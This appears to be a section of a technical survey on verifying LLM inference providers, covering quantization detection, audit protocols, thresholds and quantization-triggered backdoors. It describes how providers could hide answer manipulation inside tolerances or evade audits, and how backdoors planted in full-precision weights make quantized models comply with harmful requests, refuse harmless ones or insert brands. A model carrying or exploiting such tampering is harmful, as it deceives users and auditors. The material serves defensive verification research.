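Benchmark scores moved only a little. The table shows percentages of correct answers for the original model and its fp8 copy, at temperature 0.5.

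| Model | MMLU (general knowledge) | GSM8K (school math) | MATH (competition math) | GPQA (graduate science) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 62.8 → 62.3 | 65.4 → 61.6 | 20.4 → 15.2 | 22.6 → 20.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 59.1 → 58.7 | 36.0 → 32.3 | 9.0 → 7.6 | 21.6 → 22.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 71.9 → 71.9 | 81.8 → 79.5 | 33.3 → 32.6 | 28.8 → 27.8 |
| Llama 3 70B | 78.2 → 77.8 | 88.4 → 87.5 | 35.6 → 35.6 | 29.6 → 33.2 |
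| Qwen2 72B | 82.2 → 82.0 | 86.8 → 86.9 | 37.4 → 37.7 | 30.1 → 31.1 |

The two largest models are practically unaffected, and the fp8 copy of Llama 3 70B scored higher on GPQA. The smaller models seem to lose a few points on math, but this evidence is weaker than it looks, because the fp8 copies of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B got exactly the same score in all four runs of each of the last three benchmarks. Independent runs at temperature 0.5 should vary, so the four runs probably repeated the same answers. A provider that does not disclose its temperature can also blame a small drop on that setting. Providers can also recognize well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the correct model.

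Cai and colleagues found that Gao's test rarely detected int8 copies of the smaller models. Its power was below 20% and usually close to the 5% false positive rate. The test worked better on the 70-billion-weight Llama models, but its power fell to about the false positive rate when only a fifth of the answers came from the int8 copy. Gao's median of 77.4% therefore combines easy and hard cases. Together with the results of Zhu and colleagues, this suggests that a customer with a few hundred short answers has little chance of detecting 8-bit weights in a model of 10 billion weights or fewer.

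Log probabilities are better evidence of model substitution than text, but they are still not sufficient. Cai and colleagues ran one model under different software versions and on two types of chip, and its log probabilities differed within the first 20 tokens. They still call comparing log probabilities the strongest software method and say it can reveal even quantization, but their comparison covers only honest setups and gives no detection rate for a quantized copy. Many APIs also do not return log probabilities. Cai and colleagues conclude that software checks cannot stop a determined cheater and recommend trusted hardware instead.

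### Asking for random numbers

Customers can also choose prompts whose varying answers reveal the model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* describes IRIS, a method that prompts a model for coin flips, random integers or strings of random digits. Language models are bad at randomness, and each has its own biases, such as favoring certain digits or avoiding long runs. A classifier turns each reply into 179 measurements of these biases and scores how unusual the reply would be for the reference model.

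This makes it possible to estimate how much traffic a provider diverts. Suppose 2% of the reference's replies are unusual enough to count as suspicious, and 52% of a known substitute's replies are. If 17% of an endpoint's replies are suspicious, the diverted share is

(0.17 − 0.02) / (0.52 − 0.02) = 30%

IRIS simulated diversion by mixing replies from 17 commercial models. With 80 queries per check and 30% of the traffic diverted, it flagged the diversion 85% of the time on average and wrongly flagged 1.7% of honest cases. These rates cover the 218 of 272 model pairs that were different enough to test. The other 54 pairs were mostly closely related models.

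IRIS also shows that detection can avoid the inverse-square rule, under which halving the diverted share quadruples the text needed. If the substitute often writes replies that the reference would almost never write, a few of them are enough to detect it. In tests on commercial models, detecting diversion of 40%, 20%, 10% and 5% took roughly 8, 16, 32 and 64 queries, so halving the diverted share only doubled the number of queries. This is unlikely to work for a quantized copy of the right model, because its mistakes are mostly ones the original also sometimes makes, and the inverse-square rule still applies to pairs this similar.

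Whether a customer can detect 4-bit weights depends on the model. IRIS ran the character-pattern classifier on the answers that Gao and colleagues had collected. At 4 bits, as at 8 bits, the classifier recognized output from the 70-billion-weight Llama 3 (AUC 1.00) but not from the 8-billion-weight version (AUC 0.53). Size alone does not explain the difference, because the smallest of the three small models that Zhu and colleagues tested was the easiest to detect at 4 bits.

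The 8-bit result for the larger model is hard to reconcile with the Berkeley audit, where classifiers failed on an 8-bit Llama 3 model of the same size. The two studies used different prompts and temperatures, and their 8-bit copies may also differ. Gao's collection also contains many answers to each of a few prompts, so a classifier can learn how each version tends to answer a particular prompt. The Berkeley classifiers probably had to find a style that held across thousands of different questions. If this explains the different results, repeating prompts makes quantization easier to detect, but it also makes the audit easier for a provider to recognize.

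IRIS then compared providers that serve the same openly published model through OpenRouter. Using random-number prompts, it distinguished 14 of the 15 pairs among six providers. The test probably reacts to differences in software as well as to cheating, since otherwise at most two of the six could be running the declared model. IRIS attributes the result to both quantization and kernels. Some of the providers may also have openly declared different precisions.

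Sending more queries does not remove this problem and can make it worse. In another test, IRIS set its threshold for a 5% false positive rate and then checked fresh replies from the same endpoint. For one type of prompt, the false positive rate was 5% with 4 queries but 12% with 32, because averaging over more replies increases the effect of small errors in the threshold.

### Planting a signal in advance

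If quantization leaves too little trace in ordinary text, an auditor can add a signal to look for. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution*, from October 2026, uses the short summary of a model's reasoning that some services show next to the answer. For each approved model, the auditor secretly picks about 30% of the vocabulary and trains a small add-on that makes the summaries use those words more often. The auditor then counts the secret words in a summary and checks whether their frequency fits the model the provider claims to run.

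An optional part of the training makes the signal sensitive to precision. Let A₁₆ be the average log-probability that the model puts on the secret words at 16 bits, and A_q the same quantity when the training software simulates an int8 or int4 version. The training adds the penalty

max(0, γ − (A₁₆ − A_q))

averaged over the two lower precisions. If the secret words get 60% of the probability at 16 bits and 50% at int8, the gap in log-probability is about 0.18. With γ = 0.3 the penalty is 0.12, and it disappears only when the gap reaches 0.3. The add-on therefore learns to leave a strong signal at 16 bits that fades when someone quantizes the model.

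For three of the four models, this method caught 92% to 99.9% of int8 summaries at a 1% false positive rate. For the smallest model, Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights, it caught 11% on math, 4% on code and 45% on general questions. Even at int4, it missed most of that model's math and code summaries.

The scheme needs the provider's help because the add-on has to run whenever the service writes a summary. The provider must also be unable to extract the add-on. The scheme covers only the summary, so a provider could write the answer with a cheap model and the summary with the approved one. A rewriting step that replaced words cut detection of substituted models to 79% on average, and up to 63% of the fake summaries from one forgery attack were accepted.

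The precision penalty is also counterproductive for a verifier who permits int8. It is designed to push int8 scores further from the 16-bit ones, and the verifier must then tolerate that larger gap, which makes it easier for a different model to pass. If the rules allow quantization, the verifier should leave out the penalty or calibrate on the permitted precision.

### When the provider has an explanation

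Moonshot compared tool calls from other companies' versions of its Kimi K2 model with those from its own API. Tool calls are structured requests for another program to do something, such as run a search. Some vendors were only 61–72% similar to Moonshot's reference. For a customer whose software depends on tool calls, this is a more useful warning than a significant MMD, because it measures something that breaks in practice.

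As with DiFR's spot checks, the score does not show whether quantization or an outdated chat template is the cause. With tool calls, the cause could also be a program that misreads the model's output format.

Other audits compare an endpoint's outputs with its own past outputs, which is all that a customer of a closed model can do. The Stability Monitor study of 2025–2026 flagged a change at the provider Parasail, which attributed it to a hardware replacement. The explanation is plausible, but a customer cannot verify it, and a provider that switched to a more heavily quantized model while replacing its hardware could give the same explanation.

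A provider's output can get worse without a switch to a cheaper or quantized model, as Anthropic's did in 2025. That September, the company reported three overlapping bugs in the systems that serve its Claude models. One sent some requests to servers set up for much longer texts, and in the worst hour it affected 16% of requests to one model. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a compiler fault that sometimes gave wrong results when the software looked up the likeliest next tokens. In an outside test, a fault that affects 16% of requests looks much like a provider diverting 16% of its traffic to another model.

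Showing that a provider is dishonest therefore takes more evidence than showing that its model changed. To show a change, a customer needs only two sets of answers that differ by more than chance would explain. To show dishonesty, the customer also needs to know what the provider declared, rule out differences that honest setups produce, and explain why the departure from the declaration was not a mistake. The declaration is often the easiest of these to obtain, since a provider that labels its endpoint bf16 has made a testable claim. Ruling out a mistake is the hardest, and statistics on ordinary traffic rarely help with it.

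An endpoint that matches the reference on well-known benchmark questions but not on newly written questions of the same kind would come closer to showing intent. A wrong template or a new chip would not easily explain the gap, because neither depends on whether the provider has seen a question before. Caching could still be an innocent explanation. In 2024 Fireworks disclosed that it used semantic caching, which reuses stored answers for prompts with similar meanings, and a cache can treat common questions differently from new ones. A customer who finds such a gap would have to ask the provider about caching before making an accusation.

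## How much an attacker can hide within the permitted error

A provider that knows the tolerance could run the declared model instead of a cheaper one and alter some of the intermediate values, each by no more than the error an honest provider's hardware might produce. The aim would be to change the answer, for example to recommend a sponsor's product. Whether this works depends on how tight the limits are and on whether many small changes can add up to a different token.

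TAO, the verification system of Yao and colleagues, sets a separate error limit for each operator, a single step of the computation such as a matrix multiplication or a softmax. The models they tested have 1,000 to 5,000 operators each and run in fp32.

### The worst case for one operator

TAO has two kinds of limit. One comes from the standard model of rounding:

fl(x ∘ y) = (x ∘ y)(1 + δ), with |δ| ≤ u

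The symbol ∘ stands for addition, subtraction, multiplication or division, and fl(x ∘ y) is the rounded result that the chip stores. The relative error δ can be anything up to u, which is 2⁻²⁴ (about 6 × 10⁻⁸) in fp32.

Adding n numbers one at a time takes n − 1 roundings, and the first number goes through all of them. If s is the exact sum and ŝ the computed one, the worst case is

|ŝ − s| ≤ γ · Σ|xᵢ|, with γ = (n − 1)u / (1 − (n − 1)u)

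For a sum of 4,096 terms in fp32, the limit γ is about 2.4 × 10⁻⁴. The error can reach this limit only if every rounding pushes the result in the same direction. If the rounding errors are independent and average zero, they partly cancel, and a smaller limit of about 4u√(n − 1), or 1.5 × 10⁻⁵, holds with a probability of at least 99.93%. In bf16, u is 2⁻⁸ and the denominator of γ reaches zero at 257 terms, so the formula gives no limit from that length on. Chips mostly avoid this by adding in fp32 and rounding only the result to bf16.

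Even the smaller factor is pessimistic, because it multiplies the sum of the products' absolute values. In the earlier neuron example, the four products add up to 0.361, but their absolute values add up to 1.607.

For an operator with several steps, such as a softmax, TAO adds up the rounding errors of all steps and accounts for how later steps enlarge earlier errors. It does not carry this total over to the next operator, because the worst-case errors of thousands of operators would compound into a limit too loose to use.

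### Limits measured on real chips

The other kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs per model on four types of Nvidia chip and compared each operator's output between every pair of chips. For each operator, they recorded the differences at 22 percentiles, from the 1st to the 100th, and kept the largest value at each percentile across all inputs and pairs. They set each threshold at three times that value. An output's differences must stay below the threshold at every percentile, so an attacker cannot shift every entry by the amount that honest runs reach only in their worst entry.

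Average differences between chips were mostly between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵. They did not grow steadily with depth, although a few operators had much larger differences than their neighbors. Steady growth would weaken security by forcing wide thresholds on the last operators, where a small change has the most direct effect on the output. For Qwen3-8B, the theoretical limits were mostly between 10⁻³ and 10⁻², roughly 100 to 1,000 times looser than the measured errors. For ResNet-152, an image classifier, the theoretical limits and measured errors were both around 10⁻⁵.

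A disagreement over an answer goes through the following procedure:

1. Before any request, the model's owner publishes hashes of the weights and of the list of operators, along with the thresholds.
2. The provider runs the model and publishes a hash of the input and output. The result becomes final if nobody challenges it within a set time.
3. A challenger who gets a result outside the thresholds opens a dispute. The provider cuts the computation into consecutive slices and publishes hashes of what goes into and comes out of each. The challenger reruns them and names the first slice whose output is outside the thresholds, which means accepting everything before it. They repeat this with the named slice until one operator is left.
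4. Both sides now agree on that operator's inputs, so they only disagree about its output. If the output breaks the theoretical limit, an automatic check settles the matter. Otherwise, a committee reruns the operator and votes on whether the output meets the measured thresholds.

The dispute takes 11 to 13 rounds with two slices per round, and about three with 12 or more. During the dispute, the challenger does between 0.39 and 1.24 times the computation of one full run of the model. The committee works only if most of its members are honest. An attacker who can bribe them therefore has to pass only the theoretical check, which doesn't depend on their honesty but has looser limits.

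### What fits inside TAO's limits

Yao and colleagues tested both kinds of limit by simulating a dishonest provider that knew the weights, the input, the thresholds and the rules of the dispute. It could alter the output of any operator, but not the committee's vote or the weights, whose hashes are public. For each input, it tried to force five wrong answers, chosen at random from five groups that ranged from those closest to the leading answer to those furthest from it. The table shows the range of success rates across these groups. The last column shows how far the failed attempts on Qwen3-8B moved the margin between the leading token and the target.

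| Limit on each operator | BERT-large (text classifier) | ResNet-152 | Qwen3-8B (next token) | Qwen3-8B: margin moved, in logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest measured errors | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.77–0.87 |
| Measured errors × 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 2.05–2.26 |
| Theoretical, independent roundings | 0% | 0% | 0.6–2.4% | 7.3–8.4 |
| Theoretical, worst case | 14.6–58.6% | 0% | 6.4–12.6% | 18.9–21.2 |

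None of the 1,250 attack attempts per model got past the measured thresholds, and none of 1,000 honest runs set off a dispute. With that many attempts, the true attack success rate could still be about 0.2%.

The zero success rates for Qwen3-8B give limited reassurance, because success would have meant forcing an absurd word into the text. The reported figures imply that even in the closest group, the leading token was about 18 logits ahead of the target, making it tens of millions of times as likely. A dishonest provider would usually be content with the second most likely token. A shift of 0.77 logits is enough to put that token first if it is at least about half as likely as the leader, and a shift of 2.05 logits is enough if it is at least about an eighth as likely. This assumes that the attack can move a runner-up as far as it moved the random targets. The larger figure probably applies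 in use, because TAO's thresholds include the factor of 3.

The experiment covered only one next token per input, but ordinary prose contains many such close calls. Over a long answer, the provider could choose again at each one, and every choice would change the text that follows.

Yao and colleagues recognize that tolerated differences can change a discrete choice. They suggest, but have not tested, a fixed rule for near-ties, such as picking a token by a hash of public data, so that all honest runs agree. A rule that covered every gap an attacker could close would often pick a token much less likely than the most likely one, and noise could still move a token across the threshold for a near-tie.

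TAO also relies on money. The provider pays a deposit and loses a penalty S if a dispute goes against it. To make serving a cheaper model unprofitable, the penalty has to satisfy

S > (cost saved) / (detection rate − false positive rate)

If auditors and challengers catch 5% of cheating and never flag an honest run, the penalty must exceed 20 times the saving to deter cheating. That minimum rises to 25 times with a false positive rate of 1%, and to 100 times with 4%. A provider that stays within the thresholds is never caught, so its expected penalty is zero. Yao and colleagues argue that such an attack costs far more than the payment for the task, but this would not deter a provider that an advertiser pays separately.

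### Why bf16 leaves more room than fp32

Providers usually serve language models in bf16, not fp32. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, measured how much an attacker could gain from the difference. Their system, AFTUNE, is meant for closed models whose weights the customer cannot see. It covers both fine-tuning and the answering of requests. For each request, the provider records the activations at the boundaries between blocks of layers and sends the customer their hashes. The customer later picks blocks to check, and a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of the provider's processor, recomputes them. The check passes if

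‖ŷ − y‖ / ‖y‖ ≤ τ

where y is the recorded activation, ŷ the recomputed one, and τ the tolerance.

Jin and colleagues simulated an attacker who knew how the system worked and controlled everything outside the sealed part. For two language models, with 8 and 14 billion weights, and two image models, they looked for the smallest change to the recorded activations that would alter the model's prediction, and compared it with the error of an honest recomputation. In bf16, the successful changes were often within or near the range of honest errors, so a tolerance tight enough to stop them would also reject many honest runs. In fp32, honest errors were three to four orders of magnitude smaller, and even the smallest successful change was well above them in every configuration. They therefore recommend fp32 as the minimum precision for verifying answers, and found that fp64 reduced the errors further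 than a verifier needs.

The smallest successful changes were in late layers, where little computation remains before the output. A single τ for the whole model is therefore loosest in those layers, relative to the change an attacker needs. Larger blocks raise the smallest successful change because they leave the attacker fewer boundaries to use. They also raise the honest error because the recomputation is longer.

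Altering the weights was much harder to hide. Even in bf16, planting a trigger that makes the model misbehave took changes orders of magnitude larger than the honest errors. This comparison favored the attacker, since each change had to work for only one example, while a real backdoor has to work for many.

Jin and colleagues also note that an attacker would have to find the right change for each request before the customer expects an answer. They call this a practical obstacle, not a guarantee. The obstacle is weaker for large overnight jobs, which don't need a quick reply.

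The recommended fp32 format takes twice the memory of bf16, and few providers will accept that for the sake of an audit. The recommendation may also depend on the test hardware, since an Intel processor recomputed what Nvidia chips had produced. A verifier using the provider's own chip and software would see less noise in bf16, and Thinking Machines got identical answers by fixing the order of additions. Reducing noise this way leaves an attacker less room to hide, just as a more precise format does. Jin and colleagues did not try matched hardware, and they give neither a value for τ nor a measured false positive rate.

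Checking only some blocks gives the attacker another advantage. A 32-layer model divided into four-layer blocks has eight blocks. If the attacker alters one block and the customer checks one at random, the customer has a one-in-eight chance of checking the altered block on each request. Even then, the block might pass under a bf16 tolerance.

### A substitute's own trace, or a forged one

A trace is the set of all activations from one run of a model. A provider that served a substitute model could hand over the substitute's real trace, or it could forge a trace by making up activations that look as if the declared model had computed them. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) defines security against each separately, because a check that catches a real trace from the wrong model may miss a forged one.

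The provider commits to the trace with a Merkle tree, a tree of hashes in which a single hash at the top fixes every entry. The verifier then picks a random neuron in the output layer, a random neuron that feeds into it, and so on back to the input. At each step, it checks that the claimed activation follows from the claimed inputs and the declared model's weights. In the earlier example, the neuron's inputs should give 0.361, but a trace from the int4 copy would contain 0.504, an error of 0.143. Committing to the trace of a model with 7 billion weights took 5.8 milliseconds. A cryptographic proof of the whole computation would leave no tolerance to exploit, but it took about six and a half minutes on the same machine.

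To test a substitute's own trace, Anchuri and colleagues declared the chat version of Llama 2 with 7 billion weights but ran the base version it was fine-tuned from. Their weights differ by about 5%. The average mismatch rose from 0.013 in the first block of layers to 0.267 in the last, so it was visible even with a related model. The test used only 25 short texts.

In the forgery test, a simulated attacker tried to reconstruct activations that would fit the declared model. It knew the declared weights and had far more time than a real request would allow. Across about 3.5 million random paths, the smallest average mismatch was 0.373, which is larger than the base model's mismatch without any forging. The two experiments used different texts, but the comparison suggests that the attack was weak. A better attack might achieve a much smaller mismatch.

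In a small three-layer network, the share of forged traces that passed at every layer depended heavily on the tolerance for average mismatch. None passed at a tolerance of 0.00007, 2.5% passed at 0.0046, and all passed at 0.308. In another test, the attacker started from the declared model's output, swapped the most and least likely tokens, and adjusted the activations to match. The smallest mismatch was 0.031.

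Whether a mismatch of 0.013 or 0.031 can be detected depends on how much honest runs differ from each other, and these experiments do not compare honest runs on different chips. TAO's measurements suggest that in fp32 these differences would be much smaller than either mismatch. In bf16, rounding a single activation between 2 and 4 can change it by 0.008, which is more than half the smallest mismatch between the two Llama models.

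A single path also misses most small changes. If an attacker alters one neuron in a layer of N, the path goes through it with probability 1/N, which is 0.024% for a layer of 4,096 neurons. To have a 90% chance of catching the change, the verifier would need about 9,400 paths, which together would pass through roughly 90% of the layer. Anchuri and colleagues say that security against a provider that may choose any output and any trace is an open problem for language models.

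Their guarantee for a substitute's own trace also applies only when the two models' outputs differ by more than a chosen distance, so it does not cover an 8-bit copy that gives nearly the same answers. They leave using the protocol with a quantized declared model to future work and warn that an attacker could exploit that model's rounding errors.

### Committing before the audit

If a verifier asks for evidence only after the answer has gone out, the provider can serve customers from a cheaper model and use the declared one to respond to audits. *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (Liu, 2026) describes a protocol in which the provider commits to its evidence first. For each token, the provider passes an activation from one published layer through a sparse autoencoder, a separately trained network that rewrites the activation as a long list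 of features, few of which are active. The provider records the 32 strongest features and sends the top hash of a Merkle tree of these records with the answer. The verifier then opens random positions and compares them with reference values from a public library of 96 test prompts.

The comparison measures each difference in units of that feature's honest noise, which Liu estimated using several number formats and kernels. The tolerance, 1.509 for the smallest model, is the highest score among 112 honest runs, so none of those runs could have failed. They therefore provide little evidence about the false positive rate, which Liu estimates could be as high as 2.6%.

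Liu tested 17 attackers against declared models with 1.7 to 9 billion weights. Some ran a smaller model from the same family or a model from another family, and others trained the substitute to imitate the declared model's features. All scored above the tolerance. Against the smallest declared model, the best imitation scored 4.19, or 2.8 times the tolerance, and it predicted ordinary text noticeably worse than it had before that training. An attacker with full access to the autoencoder and the scoring rule scored no lower than 4.99.

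One strategy that does pass is to write the answer with a substitute model and then run the declared model over it, which also produces valid activation fingerprints. Liu measured this as taking 97% of the resources of honest service on one server, so an attacker would save little. The estimate ignores parallel hardware and shared computation. Karvonen and colleagues' figures for the speed of a single pass imply much larger savings, so whether this deters an attacker probably depends on how the provider sets up its machines.

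Liu derives a lower bound on the score of a forger that never runs the declared model, but as stated it is weak evidence against forgery. The library's references involve 1,472 different features and a forged entry can hold only 32, so most of the references go unmatched and the score cannot fall below about 37. But an honest entry also holds only 32 features, so the same arithmetic would make it fail. Honest runs can score below 1.5 only if the verifier compares each position with the few references that belong to it, and a forger who knew which ones those were could copy them from the public library.

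Liu does not claim to detect a fully retrained substitute. Nor does Liu claim to detect attackers who know the scoring rule, except for the one type tested. None of the 17 attackers ran a quantized copy of the declared model.

### If the rules allow quantization

None of these four studies tests an attacker who exploits a tolerance wide enough to accept 8-bit weights, but TAO's results give a rough idea of what would happen. The int8 neuron in the earlier example had a typical error of 0.006, hundreds to thousands of times the measured differences between chips and about the size of the theoretical limits for Qwen3-8B. Under the theoretical limits for independent roundings, TAO's simulated provider moved the margin by more than 7 logits, enough to pick any token at least 1/1,500 as likely as the leading one. The comparison is loose because the neuron is invented and real limits differ between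 operators, but it suggests that a tolerance this wide would give the provider considerable control over the wording.

Yao and colleagues say that errors from undeclared quantization typically fall far outside even the theoretical limits, but they report no test of this. Milder quantization might stay partly within those limits. Rounding a value between 1 and 2 to bf16 changes it by up to 0.004, so parts of a bf16 run could pass a theoretical check meant for fp32. The measured thresholds are tight enough to detect the bf16 run.

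When a provider declares its quantization, Yao and colleagues propose treating the quantized model as a separate model with its own hashes and measured thresholds. The check then has to tolerate only runtime noise, as it does when replaying the provider's exact file. If the model also rounds its activations, that noise includes occasional jumps of a full quantization step. TAO's thresholds would have to allow for these jumps, but Yao and colleagues have not measured how often they occur.

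## Tampering and hidden behaviour in quantized model files

When a verifier replays text through the provider's exact quantized file, a match shows only that the provider ran that file. If whoever quantized the original model also altered it in other ways, the provider and the verifier both run the altered model, and their results still match.

### Signed weights, unsigned conversion

Some developers sign a hash of their models' weight files so that anyone can confirm who released the files and that nobody has changed them since. But many people who run a model on their own computer download a smaller quantized version, often in GGUF, the file format of the program llama.cpp. Usually a third party made that version, and the developer's signature does not cover it. The third party can add its own signature, but this proves only who published the file. The signature would be just as valid if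 the third party had planted a backdoor, a hidden behavior that appears only under certain conditions.

Software distributors have a remedy for this problem. They publish the source code and the build instructions, other people rebuild the program, and everyone compares hashes. More than 96% of the packages in one release of the Debian operating system rebuild to identical bytes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, asked how many quantized models allow the same check. Rebuilding one takes five inputs:

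- the full-precision weights;
- the recipe, which sets the number format of each tensor (a matrix or other block of weights);
- the importance matrix, a set of statistics from sample text that tells the quantizer which weights matter most;
- the parts that are not weights, such as the chat template;
- the build environment, meaning the version of the quantizing software, the compiler and its settings, and the type of chip.

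Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026. Two contained no model file. None of the other 198 recorded the build environment, because GGUF has no field for it, and only 19 of their descriptions named the llama.cpp version. The weights and any importance matrix could be obtained for up to 148 of the 198. The 0 out of 198 result therefore measures what publishers disclose, and a verifier can still succeed by guessing the missing settings.

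### When a rebuild gives identical bytes

To see what information was missing, Liu and Tsai rebuilt two files from each of four repositories whose publisher discloses more than most. One file used Q4_K_M, a popular preset that stores most weights in about 4 bits, and the other used the 8-bit format Q8_0. When they used only the published information, one of the eight rebuilt files, a Q8_0 file, matched the original.

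Rebuilt files can fail to match the published ones partly because files named "Q4_K_M" do not all store each tensor in the same format. For three of the models, the publisher had departed from the preset by keeping some tensors at 32 bits and storing others in 5, 6 or 8 bits. When Liu and Tsai copied each tensor's format from the header of the published file, seven of the eight files matched exactly on an ordinary x86 processor. For one small model, they rebuilt all 23 versions that the publisher offered, and every version matched when they used the copied formats, while none matched when they used only the name.

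Liu and Tsai recomputed the importance matrix from the same model and sample text, but none of its 186 entries exactly matched the published version. The typical difference was only about 0.005%, yet quantizing with the recomputed matrix changed 141 of the model's 335 tensors. A publisher therefore has to release the matrix itself, not just a description of how to compute it.

The remaining cause is a compiler setting. Many chips can calculate a·b + c in one fused step, which rounds once instead of twice. With three significant digits, 1.01 × 1.01 − 1.02 gives 0.0001 in a fused step but 0 in separate steps, because 1.0201 rounds to 1.02 before the subtraction. By default, the compiler that Liu and Tsai used for Apple's arm64 chips fuses these operations, while the basic x86 build does not.

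Such a small difference matters because Q4_K_M and similar formats test several scales for each small block of weights and keep the one with the lowest error, rather than deriving the scale from the largest weight. When two scales are nearly tied, the last digit determines which one is kept, and that choice can change the stored value of every weight in the block. Q8_0 does not use this search, and its files matched on both chips in the main comparison.

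Repeated builds on the same machine always produced identical bytes. Between the two types of chip, three of the four formats tested differed by default, but all four matched once Liu and Tsai turned fusing off. This raised perplexity from 10.744 to 10.750, which is within the statistical error. The cause and the fix were already known, and a proposal to make the fix standard in llama.cpp was still open in September 2026.

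Turning off fusing does not help with files that already exist. The one file that never matched came from an older llama.cpp version, which tailors its code to the machine that builds it. Liu and Tsai tried six setups, and the best reproduced 170 of 339 tensors. Four honest rebuilds of a smaller model from the same version produced three different files, none of which matched the published one. A verifier who finds such a mismatch cannot tell whether the publisher tampered with the file or just used another compiler.

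### The detection floor

Even when honest files differ, a verifier can check whether a difference is larger than honest builds produce. Liu and Tsai measured each weight's change in standard deviations of the weights in its tensor. In a Q4_K_M file with 1.5 billion weights, turning fusing on changed 0.22% of the weights, typically by 0.014 standard deviations. Moving a stored 4-bit value to the next step changes the weight by about 0.27 standard deviations, roughly 20 times as much. Their test therefore counts the weights that moved by more than 0.1 standard deviations.

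To find the smallest tampering the test detects, they moved randomly chosen weights in an honest build by one step and compared the result with the verifier's reference. They defined the detection floor as the smallest share of altered weights at which the AUC reached 0.99 in all five repetitions. The floor was 0.02% for tensors in the 4-bit format and 0.05% for a 6-bit format, because most single steps in the 6-bit format are smaller than the 0.1 cutoff.

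The floor rises with the number of build environments the verifier has to allow for. The table gives the number of hidden edits for this model's 1.1 billion 4-bit weights.

| What the verifier knows | Honest weights that moved by more than 0.1 | Smallest detectable tampering | Edits that stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can repeat the exact build | none | a single edit | none |
| Knows the two environments, which differ little | 0.018% | 0.02% | about 200,000 |
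| Must allow for any of five pairs of environments | up to 0.19% | 0.2% | about 2 million |

The test in the last row flags a model if more than 0.19% of its weights moved by over 0.1. Liu and Tsai took this limit from the noisiest of the five honest pairs, so none of the five could fail, and it was tested on only one other published file. The test in the second row checks individual tensors. At a false positive rate of 1% per tensor, a model with about 200 tensors would produce about two false alarms, so judging a whole file would need a stricter limit.

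Counting moved weights misses tampering that makes only a few very large edits, so Liu and Tsai added a check on the single largest change. The largest change in untampered files was at most 2.36 standard deviations, while moving one weight as far as its format allows produced a change of 2.40 to 2.52. The check works, but the gap between the two ranges is only 0.04 standard deviations.

### Below the floor

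Random edits are the easiest to detect. Liu and Tsai also tested three less random edits, the simplest of which multiplied every scale in the file by the same factor. A factor of 1.005 passed all the checks and raised perplexity by 0.29%. A factor of 1.02 ruined the model, and the test detected it.

An attacker can also pick weights whose steps are small. For about 0.43% of the 4-bit weights, one step is less than 0.1 standard deviations, which gives the attacker 4.7 million undetectable edits. Because they are chosen for their small steps, these are the weakest edits available, and together they changed the weights four to eight times less than the same number of edits placed at random.

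In the third and more serious case, Liu and Tsai made the model complete "The opposite of hot is" with "hot" without changing any weight by more than 0.1 standard deviations. In this model, a token's logit is the product of the last activation and that token's row in a table of weights, so many tiny changes to one row can add up to a large change in the logit if they all push it the same way. The method worked on two of three prompts, and edits to one row could close a gap of about 4 logits. Small permitted changes add up in the same way when a provider alters activations at serving time.

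For this reason, Liu and Tsai recommend making quantization reproducible rather than proposing their statistic as a defense. The quantizer would sign a list of all five inputs, and independent parties would rebuild the file and post their results to a public log that nobody can edit afterward. If all honest builds agree, one honest rebuilder is enough to expose any change, however small.

### Checking only a sample

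Rebuilding a large file takes time, so a verifier might rebuild only some of its blocks. Suppose the file has N blocks, an attacker altered m of them, and the verifier rebuilds k at random. The probability of hitting at least one altered block is

P = 1 − C(N − m, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. With 10 blocks, 2 of them altered and 3 checked, P is 1 − 56/120, or about 53%. In general

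1 − e^(−km/N) ≤ P ≤ km/N

so the verifier needs a number of checks proportional to N/m. A model with 7 billion weights has about 27 million blocks of 256 weights. If 100 are altered, about 810,000 checks are enough for a 95% chance of detection, or 3% of the file. If only one is altered, the verifier has to rebuild 95% of the file.

The verifier also has to confirm that the original weights used for each check are the signed ones. If the developer signed a single hash of the whole file, the verifier has to download all 14 GB to do this. Sampling therefore saves little work in finding the small, targeted edits that are hardest to detect by other means.

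### Backdoors that quantization switches on

Rebuilding a quantized file exactly shows only that it follows from its inputs. In a quantization-conditioned backdoor, the attacker tampers with the full-precision model so that it behaves well until someone quantizes it. Rounding makes this possible because it maps a range of original values to one stored value. Two full-precision models that behave differently can therefore become the same quantized model, so testing a model before quantization gives limited assurance about how it will behave afterwards.

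In *ReQOR*, Seo, Park and Park (2026) tested defenses against several published attacks of this type. In one attack, a Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion weights complied with none of 150 harmful requests at full precision and with 82% after quantization, averaged over one 8-bit and two 4-bit formats. Other versions made a quantized model refuse harmless requests or mention a particular brand. In *Quantization as a Malicious Task*, Yang, Tsai and Yu (2026) reported a Gemma model that inserted a chosen keyword into 0.07% of its answers at full precision and 93% at 8 bits. Its MMLU score was 39.0% before and 39.3% after, so a customer who checked only general ability would not have noticed the change.

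Such a file would pass every check described so far. The signature on the original weights is valid, the rebuild matches byte for byte, and a provider that serves the file as declared produces exactly the activations the verifier expects. Liu and Tsai exclude these attacks from their method because the person who quantizes the model does nothing wrong.

### Does malicious drift look different?

Seo and colleagues measured the drift in each module, a single weight matrix and the multiplication it performs. To separate a module's own rounding error from errors passed on by earlier modules, they ran the quantized model, took the input x that reached a module, and gave the same x to the full-precision version of that module:

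c(x) = f_F(x) − f_Q(x)

Here f_F and f_Q are the outputs of the full-precision and quantized modules. The researchers collected c(x) over many harmless inputs and looked for the directions in which it was largest. For comparison, they did the same with clean versions of three models.

| Model and planted behavior | Size of drift, attacked ÷ clean | Share of drift energy in its main direction: clean | Share of drift energy in its main direction: attacked |
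|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, brand mentions | 1.21 | 25% | 40% |
| Gemma-2-2B, harmful compliance | 1.17 | 22% | 32% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, needless refusals | 1.15 | 16% | 32% |

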